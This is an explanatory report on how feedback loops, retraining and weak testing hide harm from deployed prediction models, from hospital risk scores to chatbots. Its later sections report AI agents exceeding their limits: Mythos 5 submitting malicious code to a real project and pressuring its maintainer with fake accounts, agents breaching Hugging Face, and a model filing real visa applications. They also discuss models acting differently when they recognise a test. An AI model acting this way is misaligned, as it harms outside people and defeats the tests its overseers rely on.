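Van Amsterdam's group calls a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, and *harmful* if some group of patients does worse than before. They prove that the AUC cannot fall when doctors treat the patients predicted to do well and the treatment makes no group worse. This holds however accurate the model was at first, so a high AUC on old records does not rule out harm.

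The proof uses a very simple hospital. Patients differ in one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth. There is one treatment, which doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one, and the model now makes them treat only one of the two groups. The mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's outcomes can then change, and the AUC rises if the change widens the gap between the groups. That may be good or bad for the patients:

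| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good forecasts | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with good forecasts | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row. The last row could describe a model that picks out people at high risk of a heart attack for a new preventive drug. If the drug works, their risk moves closer to everyone else's, the two groups become harder to tell apart, and the AUC falls.

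Hospitals should be careful with this table, since few have treated everyone or no one, and their mix of patients rarely stays the same. The researchers recommend it only for looking back at models that went into use without a proper test. They also calculated what happens under many combinations of treatment effects. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when no effect was extreme, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The calculations used no patient data, so they cannot show how often this happens.

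Doctors sometimes use forecasts as the example describes. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam's group cites it as an instance of the practice, not as a case of proven harm.

### A warning that retraining removes

A calibration test would have caught the problem at the cancer centre, because the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived.

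Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. If a model is calibrated on the old records and still calibrated after release, then for each group either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment did not affect outcomes. In this setting, a model that changes any group's outcomes, for better or worse, must therefore lose its calibration, even though developers usually hope for good calibration at both times.

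The proof assumes that each group has its own forecast, but a real model may give the same forecast to many kinds of patient. If some of these patients then do better than before and others do worse, the changes can cancel out, and the model can stay calibrated while it harms people.

When calibration fails, developers often retrain the model on recent records. At the cancer centre, the new version would forecast 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow-growing ones. Both forecasts would be correct, the AUC would still be 0.71, and the centre would go on refusing radiotherapy to the same patients. Further retraining would produce the same model. The deaths would continue, with no calibration error to warn of them. Van Amsterdam's group notes that US and European regulators ask for monitoring after release, but that their guidance mostly concerns predictive performance.

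### From 9% to 0%

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who has had a stem-cell transplant and now has severe lung failure. The last resort is ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO takes a lot of staff and equipment and can cause serious complications, so the hospital does not offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 estimates this patient's chance at 9%, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies.

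Over the next five years, the hospital refuses ECMO to other transplant patients for the same reason. When the developer retrains the model on the records from those years, its forecast for such patients drops to 0%.

If the original 9% survival figure was right, and every survivor had needed ECMO, the rule causes nine more deaths among every 100 of these patients. A prediction that they will all die would have been right for 91 of every 100 patients before the rule and for all 100 after it.

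The new forecast is correct in the sense that patients like this die without ECMO. But the doctor needs to know how they would do with it, and the recent records contain no transplant patients who received it. The first forecast was only one point below the cut-off, so a modest improvement in ECMO technology could have made these patients eligible without the hospital ever finding out.

The rule also assumes that a patient with a high risk of death has little to gain from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that this may be true of some patients, such as those with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant. But others may benefit from ECMO even though most of them will die.

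Doctors made self-fulfilling forecasts long before they had AI. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* accepts that machine learning could make the problem worse, but suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Large datasets may also include patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast, and their outcomes could show whether the treatment works. This evidence would be imperfect, because a doctor who overrides a forecast may have seen something in the patient that isn't in the record.

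A forecast can prevent doctors from learning even when it harms nobody. For example, doctors may stop treating a patient because a model predicts death, when the patient would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls this an operative self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that the prediction changed how the outcome came about but not the outcome itself. The death makes the model look accurate, but doctors can't tell from it whether treatment would have saved the patient.

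### When a useful model looks broken

Balcarcel and colleagues' second example works in the opposite direction. A model warns doctors that a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up. If the model predicts a 60% risk for each of 100 patients and the treatment halves that risk, only 30 of them develop low blood pressure. The model then seems to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, and a more effective treatment would make the overestimate seem even larger.

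A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might switch it off and lose the benefit. Retraining could be just as bad. The new version would learn that these patients have a 30% risk, which may be too low to prompt early treatment. Without that treatment, their risk would return to 60%.

Van Amsterdam's group suggests that this effect could help explain disappointing results such as those of Wong and colleagues, who tested a widely used sepsis model in 2021. A model that works badly in new hospitals would also get a low AUC, so we cannot tell from the score alone whether a model failed or succeeded.

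### Three ways for models to spoil each other's data

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Akhil Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used simulations to estimate how much accuracy a hospital's prediction models could lose in this way. They drew on the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in the first five days after admission. The researchers varied how often doctors acted on the predictions and how well the treatment worked.

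They set the models to flag 90% of the patients who would have the outcome. For the first two scenarios, they measured *specificity*, the share of the other patients whom a model does not flag.

| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Retraining a model that predicts death, once, after doctors have used it | 9 to 39% of specificity |
| Building a model that predicts death after doctors have used one for kidney injury | 8 to 15% of specificity |
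| Using both models at the same time | 1 to 28% of each model's effective accuracy |

The first loss has the same cause as in the sepsis model. Patients who looked likely to die survived because doctors acted, so the retrained model underestimates how dangerous their symptoms are.

In the second scenario, the new model has never influenced anyone, but its training data have already changed. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* gives a similar example. A model that helps doctors prevent sepsis also prevents the deaths that would have followed, so a later model for predicting death learns from altered records. The team building the later model may not know that the earlier one was in use.

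The third scenario can happen without retraining. If doctors act on one model's prediction, the patient's condition changes, which makes the other model's prediction out of date. This is a hidden loop like those Sculley's group described, in which two systems influence each other only through their effects on the world.

These losses show how much less useful a model could become. They don't measure harm, because the simulated patients benefited from the predictions. If a model's specificity fell from 70% to 50%, for example, false alarms would rise from 30 to 50 per 100 patients who were not going to have the outcome. Doctors would order more unnecessary tests and might start to ignore the alarms.

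The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on doctors' behaviour and the quality of the treatment, which hospitals rarely know in advance. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. They recommend that hospitals record which patients' care a model has influenced, because developers cannot otherwise separate the affected records from the rest.

A drop in a real model's accuracy can also have causes unrelated to feedback. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts, and that one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off. A hospital has to rule out such changes before attributing the drop to a feedback loop.

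### Errors that grow when doctors trust the model

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates doctors who cause the outcome the model predicts, unlike Vaid's simulated doctors, who prevented it. When the model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure. If the prediction was wrong, the patient dies when they would otherwise have lived, and the prediction is recorded as correct.

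The opposite mistake does not spread this way. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will live, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the error appears in the record.

Adam's team used records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. The first model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who survived. The simulated doctors followed every prediction, and the researchers changed the records to match, then retrained the model on them. After each update they reset the model's cut-off, aiming to return the false-alarm rate to 20%, but they could check that rate only against records that now included wrong labels. False alarms became more common with each update when the researchers tested the model on separate patients whose records it had not affected.

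In a test with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the AUC stayed stable throughout. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, and that order hardly changed. But the line between "will live" and "will die" gradually moved towards healthier patients. A hospital that compared versions by AUC would have seen no difference between them.

The study's assumptions are extreme. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 would die anyway. The model would also wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900 survivors, and if all of those died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280. No hospital would overlook that increase. With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 20%, there would be nine extra deaths, which a hospital could easily overlook. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and it is better evidence of how the error goes unnoticed than of how fast it would grow.

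False alarms rose more slowly when doctors followed the model only some of the time. In another test, doctors trusted the model less as its false-alarm rate increased, which helped with one type of model but not with another. That test gave doctors an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers set their trust using the original, unaltered records. Real doctors would see patients die as predicted and might trust the model more.

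In the simulation, a model could also perform poorly whether or not its developer updated it. A model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did much worse than one retrained every year on unaffected records, but better than one retrained every year on records that its own predictions had changed.

Retraining usually helps when predictions do not affect the records. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed between 2018 and 2023. Retraining it twice a year raised its average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The AUC was again an incomplete measure. Without retraining, it was slightly higher in those years than in the training data (0.875 against 0.860), but the average daily error in the number of beds had grown from 0.04 to 7.42.

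Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, looked for choices that make the errors grow faster, again assuming that every wrong prediction of death comes true. One such choice is the cut-off for predicting death. The cut-off with the best initial F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, had a false-alarm rate of 19%. A cut-off with a slightly lower score had a false-alarm rate of 9% and gave the better model after the first few simulated years.

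The largest neural network was the most accurate once it had enough unaffected data. But with a 20% false-alarm rate, the larger networks deteriorated much faster than logistic regression because they fitted the wrong labels more closely. A developer who picks the model with the best test score before release may therefore pick the one that the feedback loop will damage most.

Keeping old data helped, as it did in the experiments on model collapse. Frequent updates did no extra damage if the developer kept all the earlier records, but they did more damage if each update used only recent records. The most effective remedy on the hospital data was to exclude from retraining every patient the model had predicted would die. That stops the errors from feeding back, but the model then learns little more about the patients it flags.

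Hospitals often check a new model in a *silent trial*, in which doctors do not see its predictions about current patients. Adam's team points out that such a trial cannot detect this problem. The hidden predictions do not affect treatment, so the loop starts only after the model has passed the trial and doctors begin to see its predictions.

Long chains of updates may be uncommon in hospitals so far. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review of models in clinical use, suggests that many of them have no plan for updates. The studies of their impact consistently reported success, although the review rated many of the models at high risk of bias. If nobody updates a model, its errors cannot carry over to a later version, but it can still do harm, as at the imaginary cancer centre, where the ten deaths occurred before any retraining.

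### SPARRA: a new version trained on the old one's effects

Scotland's SPARRA model, which has gone through several versions, estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. According to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the scores cover about 80% of the country's residents and come out every month. General practitioners (GPs) can look up a patient's score and arrange extra care.

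The third version came into use in 2012–13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth, which was trained on records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Throughout that time, GPs could see the third version's scores and act on them.

Suppose a patient has a 40% risk of an emergency admission. The third version reports 40%, the GP arranges extra check-ups, and the risk falls to 25%. The fourth version learns from the records that patients like this have a 25% risk, which is correct only while GPs are using the third version's score. If the fourth version replaces the third, the GP sees the lower score and may not arrange the check-ups, in which case the risk returns to 40%. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) had already described this problem for risk scores in general in *Model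 updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*.

The developers propose giving GPs the higher of the two scores, in this case 40%. This slightly reduces the AUC and calibration, but it protects patients from an underestimate. If the third version had overestimated someone's risk, however, the GP would still see the inflated score and might give that person time that another patient needed more.

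The loop also makes the versions harder to compare. The fourth version raised the AUC only from 0.781 to 0.799, but among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more went on to have an emergency than among the third version's top 50,000. Some of that difference may be due to the third version's success, because if a GP acted on a high score from that version and prevented an admission, the test counted the score as a mistake.

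In another test, the team trained a model on data up to May 2014 and used it unchanged until 2017, and its performance did not decline. This is good evidence that the model can stay stable for a few years. We can learn little from it about replacing the third version, because GPs had access to that version's scores the whole time.

Nobody knows how strongly the third version of SPARRA has affected the records, because GPs across Scotland can use it and Liley and colleagues could not observe healthcare there without it. SPARRA is a real example of a developer finding a hazard before release, but the study does not report that any patient came to harm.

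The team also had to decide what the model should predict. Some people die without first going to hospital as an emergency, so the team counted a death as equivalent to an emergency admission. If it had counted these people as having had no admission, the model would have learned to treat their deaths as a good result and given low scores to people at risk of sudden death. These deaths made up about 5% of the events in the data, so the wrong choice might hardly have affected the overall accuracy.

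### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined an American algorithm that chose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted the wrong thing because it used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. Although sick people usually cost more, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

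As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 18% to 47%.

Ordinary validation could not have revealed the error, because it compares predictions with the outcome the developer chose to record. Here that outcome was cost, and Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same, so the algorithm was calibrated for both groups. Predicting cost more accurately would have kept the bias, because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Obermeyer's team found the bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health, the number of chronic illnesses.

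This study documents a bias in a real system that affected patients' access to care, unlike the cancer centre or the intensive-care simulations. It did not measure how much their health suffered or compare successive versions of the system. Retraining could increase or reduce the bias. Extra care costs money, so the next version might predict higher costs for patients already in the programme, and they would keep their places. If the programme prevented emergencies, the next version might predict lower costs for them, and they would lose their places. A developer could find out which was happening only by recording who had received the extra care.

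## Why harm is detected late

A hospital that records whom it treated can at least go back and look for harm, but most AI developers have only test prompts, average scores and the complaints that reach them. These can all be accurate while a harm grows over several versions, often because of simple arithmetic.

### Too rare for the test, common in use

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A developer who tries 10,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If people then have 10 million conversations with the chatbot each day, it gives dangerous advice in about 100 of them.

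Under the statistical *rule of three*, if a test of *n* cases produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. At that rate, the developer would expect three failures and would have only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none. A developer who sees no failures in 10,000 prompts can therefore rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, but a model that handles 10 million prompts a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 prompts without a failure, and has to start again with each new version.

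If a chatbot's first version failed on 1 in 100,000 prompts and a feedback loop doubled that rate with each release, a developer who tested each version on 10,000 prompts would have about an even chance of seeing at least one failure in the first three versions. At 10 million prompts a day, the third version would fail 400 times a day.

A prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries will almost always look safe if a developer tries it only once, so running each prompt many times can reveal rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce that behaviour.

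Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have a failure chance of at least 1 in a million (1 in 10⁶), and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. Under the method's assumption that this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 would fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

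The team tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

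These forecasts are useful, but they depend on the test prompts resembling what people will ask, which is hard to guarantee when users keep finding new uses for a product. The experiments also covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of requests. A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also forecast the risk of unseen queries reliably, but its imagined deployment was little more than twice the size of its test (70% and 30% of 7,725 queries).

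### A small group inside a large average

Suppose a model makes errors for 5% of its users, and a new version raises that rate to 15% for a group that makes up 2% of users. The overall error rate rises only to 5.2%. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 20 from the group, and the expected number of errors among them would rise from one to three.

The developer would need about 190,000 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it tested only members of the group, it would need about 140 per version. If the same release cut errors among everyone else from 5% to 4.7%, the overall rate would drop to 4.9% and the release would look like an improvement.

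Language tests show how large such hidden gaps can be. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Slovenian common-sense test on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. A developer who tested only in standard Slovenian would have missed this loss. Because the test didn't compare model versions, it doesn't show whether the gap is growing.

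Testing the group separately requires knowing who is in it, and the coding tool's log cannot be used to identify the blind people who later visit its customers' websites.

### Ten steps that each look like noise

The number of cases a developer needs in order to compare two versions is roughly

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²,

where *p* is the average of the two failure rates and *d* is the difference between them. At a failure rate near 10%, detecting a change of 5 points takes about 580 cases per version. Detecting a change of half a point takes about 58,000, because a change one tenth the size needs a hundred times as many cases.

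Suppose the failure rate rises from 7.5% to 12.5% over ten releases, half a point at a time, and the developer compares each version with the previous one, testing each on 1,000 fresh items. Chance alone makes two such results differ by about 1.3 points, so the developer ignores any gap smaller than 2.6. Each comparison then has about a 6% chance of triggering an alarm, compared with 2.5% if the failure rate hadn't changed. All ten comparisons are slightly more likely than not to pass without an alarm. Comparing the last version directly with the original would detect the rise 96% of the time.

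Testing both versions on the same items reduces the number of cases needed, because the versions tend to fail on the same ones. Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.9 between the answers of variants of one small model. At a correlation of 0.9, the number needed falls from 58,000 to 5,800, which is still more than many benchmarks contain.

Medical researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*. Regulators sometimes approve a new drug if it is no more than a set margin worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the last, quality can slip a little each time. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic software that a manufacturer may update without a new review, as the US Food and Drug Administration had proposed allowing.

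In one simulation, a regulator approves an update to diagnostic software if it improves either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) and worsens the other by at most 5 points. The manufacturer's first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity. The second gains 1.25 points of sensitivity and loses 2.5 of specificity. Each update passes when compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. When the regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, the software ended up significantly worse than the original on both measures.

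Comparing updates only with the original version can also fail. In another scenario, the manufacturer's proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. A regulator that compared them only with the original approved almost all of them, including the declines, because a version much worse than the last one could still beat a weak original. Comparing with the last version worked best in this scenario. Feng and colleagues get better protection by comparing each update with every version approved so far, which blocked few real improvements in their simulations.

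The first scenario was designed to produce a decline, so it can't show how often real manufacturers cause one. The analysis also focuses on a patient population that stays the same. When the population changes, a fall in the score may be due to the change in patients rather than the software.

### Harm that appears after the version has gone

A fixed reference does not help if the harm takes longer to appear than the version lasts. Suppose one version of a chatbot tends to reassure people who describe worrying symptoms, and as a result their illnesses are not diagnosed until a year later. If the company releases a new version every two months, six newer versions will have come out by then. At the five-hour pace of Cursor's Composer, there could be about 1,750. Some of these newer versions may have been trained on the conversations containing the bad advice.

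Anyone who used the chatbot all year will have used six versions. Suppose 1.2% of people normally suffer this harm in a year, or 0.2% in each two-month period, and one bad version doubles the risk during its two months of use. The yearly figure rises only to 1.4%. Detecting that rise would take about 51,000 people in each group, compared with about 12,000 if researchers could look at those two months alone. Even then, researchers could not tell from the yearly figure which of the six versions was responsible.

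Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer whose developer, GRAIL, checks each result against whether a doctor diagnoses cancer within 30 months. If GRAIL updated the test every two months, it would release 15 newer versions before the final results for the first were in. If it waited for those results before each update, it would release one version every two and a half years.

Few companies will wait that long, so most judge a release by a measure that changes sooner, such as user behavior in a seven-day A/B test. This measure has the same weakness as other proxy metrics, and companies can't compare it with the real outcome until much later.

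### People whose outcome nobody learns

For some people the relevant outcome never occurs, because a lender refused them a loan, an employer rejected them or a hospital did not treat them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, the lender accepts 600, and 30 of those default. The lender knows that 570 repaid but not whether the 400 rejected applicants would have. The share of all applicants who would have repaid could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range, although it would reduce uncertainty about rare failures. With a million applicants and the same proportions, the range would still be 57% to 97%.

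Suppose the next version also refuses 100 people the old one accepted, 95 of whom would have repaid. The lender now accepts 500 people and 25 default, so the recorded default rate is still 5%. The lender's report does not show that 95 people were refused loans they would have repaid.

Medical records can have the same gap. Feng and colleagues note that the true diagnosis might be unobservable for some patients. For example, a patient with a reassuring test result may skip the examination that would have found the cancer, and the missed diagnosis can then be recorded as a correct one. Sometimes measured performance improves while patients do worse, as with the AUC at the imaginary cancer centre.

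### Tests that a model recognises

These calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. But a model might misbehave in 10% of situations and never when it recognises a test. If the first version recognises 10% of tests and the next recognises 90%, the developer will measure misbehaviour rates of 9% and then 1%, even though both versions misbehave equally often in use.

Something like this may have happened with recent Claude models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.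 In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who runs the project into accepting it. It referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which the institute published in October 2026. They counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the models' written reasoning to find out why the other attempts had stopped.

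| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
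| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the fall from 60% to 1% or less in the later Claude models is due to better alignment (acting as intended and respecting limits) and how much to the models recognizing the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models suspected this much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on how much each contributed.

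Recognizing a test can also raise the measured rate, because a model may attack more readily if it concludes that its targets do not exist. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. When Anthropic replayed a similar incident of its own in simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

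However, this is not a good reason to dismiss such results, because Mythos 5 had called its targets simulated when they were real. The institute replayed that attack in simulation, making up to 16 changes to the model's notes to state or suggest that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 changes, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person, so a safety test made up of questions would usually have missed this behavior.

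Most of the other models in the replay also attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm, but the size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Detection can also be delayed because a harmful tendency in one version may do no damage until a successor has the skill to act on it. In the last column of the table, GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but mostly because of practical obstacles rather than ethical objections. The two newer OpenAI models in the table are more capable, and they attacked in 7% and 32% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain the rise. Even though GPT-5.5 delivered no malicious code in 500 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 0.6% by the rule of three, and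 perhaps higher because the runs repeat the same 100 exercises.

### When millions of users are the better test

Wide use also exposes some failures much faster than testing does. At 10 million uses a day, it takes 43 minutes to accumulate the 300,000 cases needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. If a failure occurs at that rate and only one in a hundred of the people affected complains, the company will get about one complaint a day, and the chance of three days without one is 5%. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days.

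At this scale, a company can also detect small steps the same day if software can count the failures, as it could with mentions of goblins. The 58,000 cases needed to detect a half-point change arrive in less than nine minutes of traffic. Jones and colleagues suggest using live traffic for rare failures as well. A monitor could track the highest elicitation probability seen so far and warn the developer that a failure is becoming more likely before it happens.

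More traffic does not help a company detect harm that nobody records. Even after ten million more uses, the company will not learn of such harm to a borrower who was refused a loan or a blind visitor to someone else's website.

### What reaches the public record

Public databases depend even more on somebody noticing the harm. Human editors at the AI Incident Database review reports of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

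These counts are too far apart for either to be a measure of how much harm AI does. The increase may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it. The AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that its figures for past years keep changing as editors add cases. Both are useful for finding failures that somebody has already traced to AI, but a slow rise in errors for 2% of a product's users is unlikely to make the news.

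Official schemes cover a narrower range of events. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to report critical safety incidents, such as loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours for the most urgent risks. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

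Even a dramatic incident can fall outside mandatory reporting rules. In the summer of 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says that California officials judged the incident below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, firms that the agents had breached, and government testers. A biased loan model or a web form that blind people cannot use would fall even further below a threshold written for catastrophes.

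*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after the Hugging Face incident became known, other developers quickly found similar incidents that had not been discovered or disclosed. The speed suggests that the evidence was already available and that the companies had not been looking for it. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the AISI incident was discovered on 28 July because the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, not because of a test result.

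*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a longer delay. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but developers cannot disclose an incident until they notice it.

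## What has been shown to break or expose the loop

Developers can break a feedback loop by keeping a model's outputs from shaping the next version, or expose it by measuring something the model has not influenced. Some remedies have been proven mathematically, but only under specific assumptions. Others have worked in an experiment or in one product, and some are only recommendations.

| Remedy | Part of the loop it acts on | Best evidence so far |
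|---|---|---|
| Comparing each version with all earlier ones | Decision to release | Proof and simulation |
| Keeping a random group outside the model's influence | Training and test data | Proof and simulation |
| Monitoring with causal inference | Measured accuracy | Derivation and simulation |
| Bias correction in recommenders | Mostly training | Simulations and live tests |
| Sealed tests | Choice among candidates | Experiments and contests |
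| Judges from unrelated model families | Rewards and grading | One-step experiment |
| Disclosing how many variants a company tried | Choice among candidates | One leaderboard's policy |
| Staged release and rollback | Number of people exposed | Deployment |
| Cluster-randomised trials | Decision to release | Recommended for hospital models |
| Prediction under intervention | What the model predicts | Recommended for hospital models |

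Proofs and experiments also support keeping human data in the training set, sampling answers instead of always choosing the most likely one, and discarding some of the records that police patrols generate.

### Comparing each version with all earlier ones

Feng and colleagues simulated diagnostic software that slowly got worse. When each update was compared only with the last version, the share of sick patients detected fell from 79% to 72%. Under a stricter policy, which compared each update with every version approved so far, detection stayed at 78%. In another scenario, where the software improved and then fluctuated, detection ended at 80% under the stricter policy and at 75% when updates were compared only with the original version.

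The policy also limits mistakes from repeated testing. If each of 15 unacceptable updates has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 54% chance that at least one will pass. Feng's group therefore divides a fixed error budget among the tests. In the simulations, this budget allowed at most 0.2 bad approvals on average in any 15 consecutive rounds. The group proves that the limit holds if the patient population stays the same and each test uses newly collected cases.

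The method requires the developer to keep old versions running and find the correct diagnoses for each new batch of patients. It can also fail when the patient population changes so much that which version is better varies from month to month. In a simulation of such changes, the checked updates ended with 63% detection, compared with 77% for the original version without updates. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was smaller (69% against 71%).

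Comparing versions with a fixed reference reveals a decline only in what the developer measures. If the test for web forms checks only whether they submit their data, comparing ten versions will not reveal that screen-reader labels are missing.

### Keeping some people outside the loop

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training each new version of a medical risk score only on a *holdout group*, a set of randomly chosen patients whose doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist. These patients' records therefore show the risk the score is meant to predict. This would avoid the problem with SPARRA, whose fourth version learned from patients whose GPs could already act on the third version's scores.

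Patients in the group lose any benefit of the score, so the group should be no larger than necessary. If a health service holds out *n* of its *N* patients, the total cost is

*k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*).

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on *n* people. The cost could be the number of people who fall ill. A larger group makes the next score more accurate, but each extra patient improves it less, so at some size the total cost is lowest.

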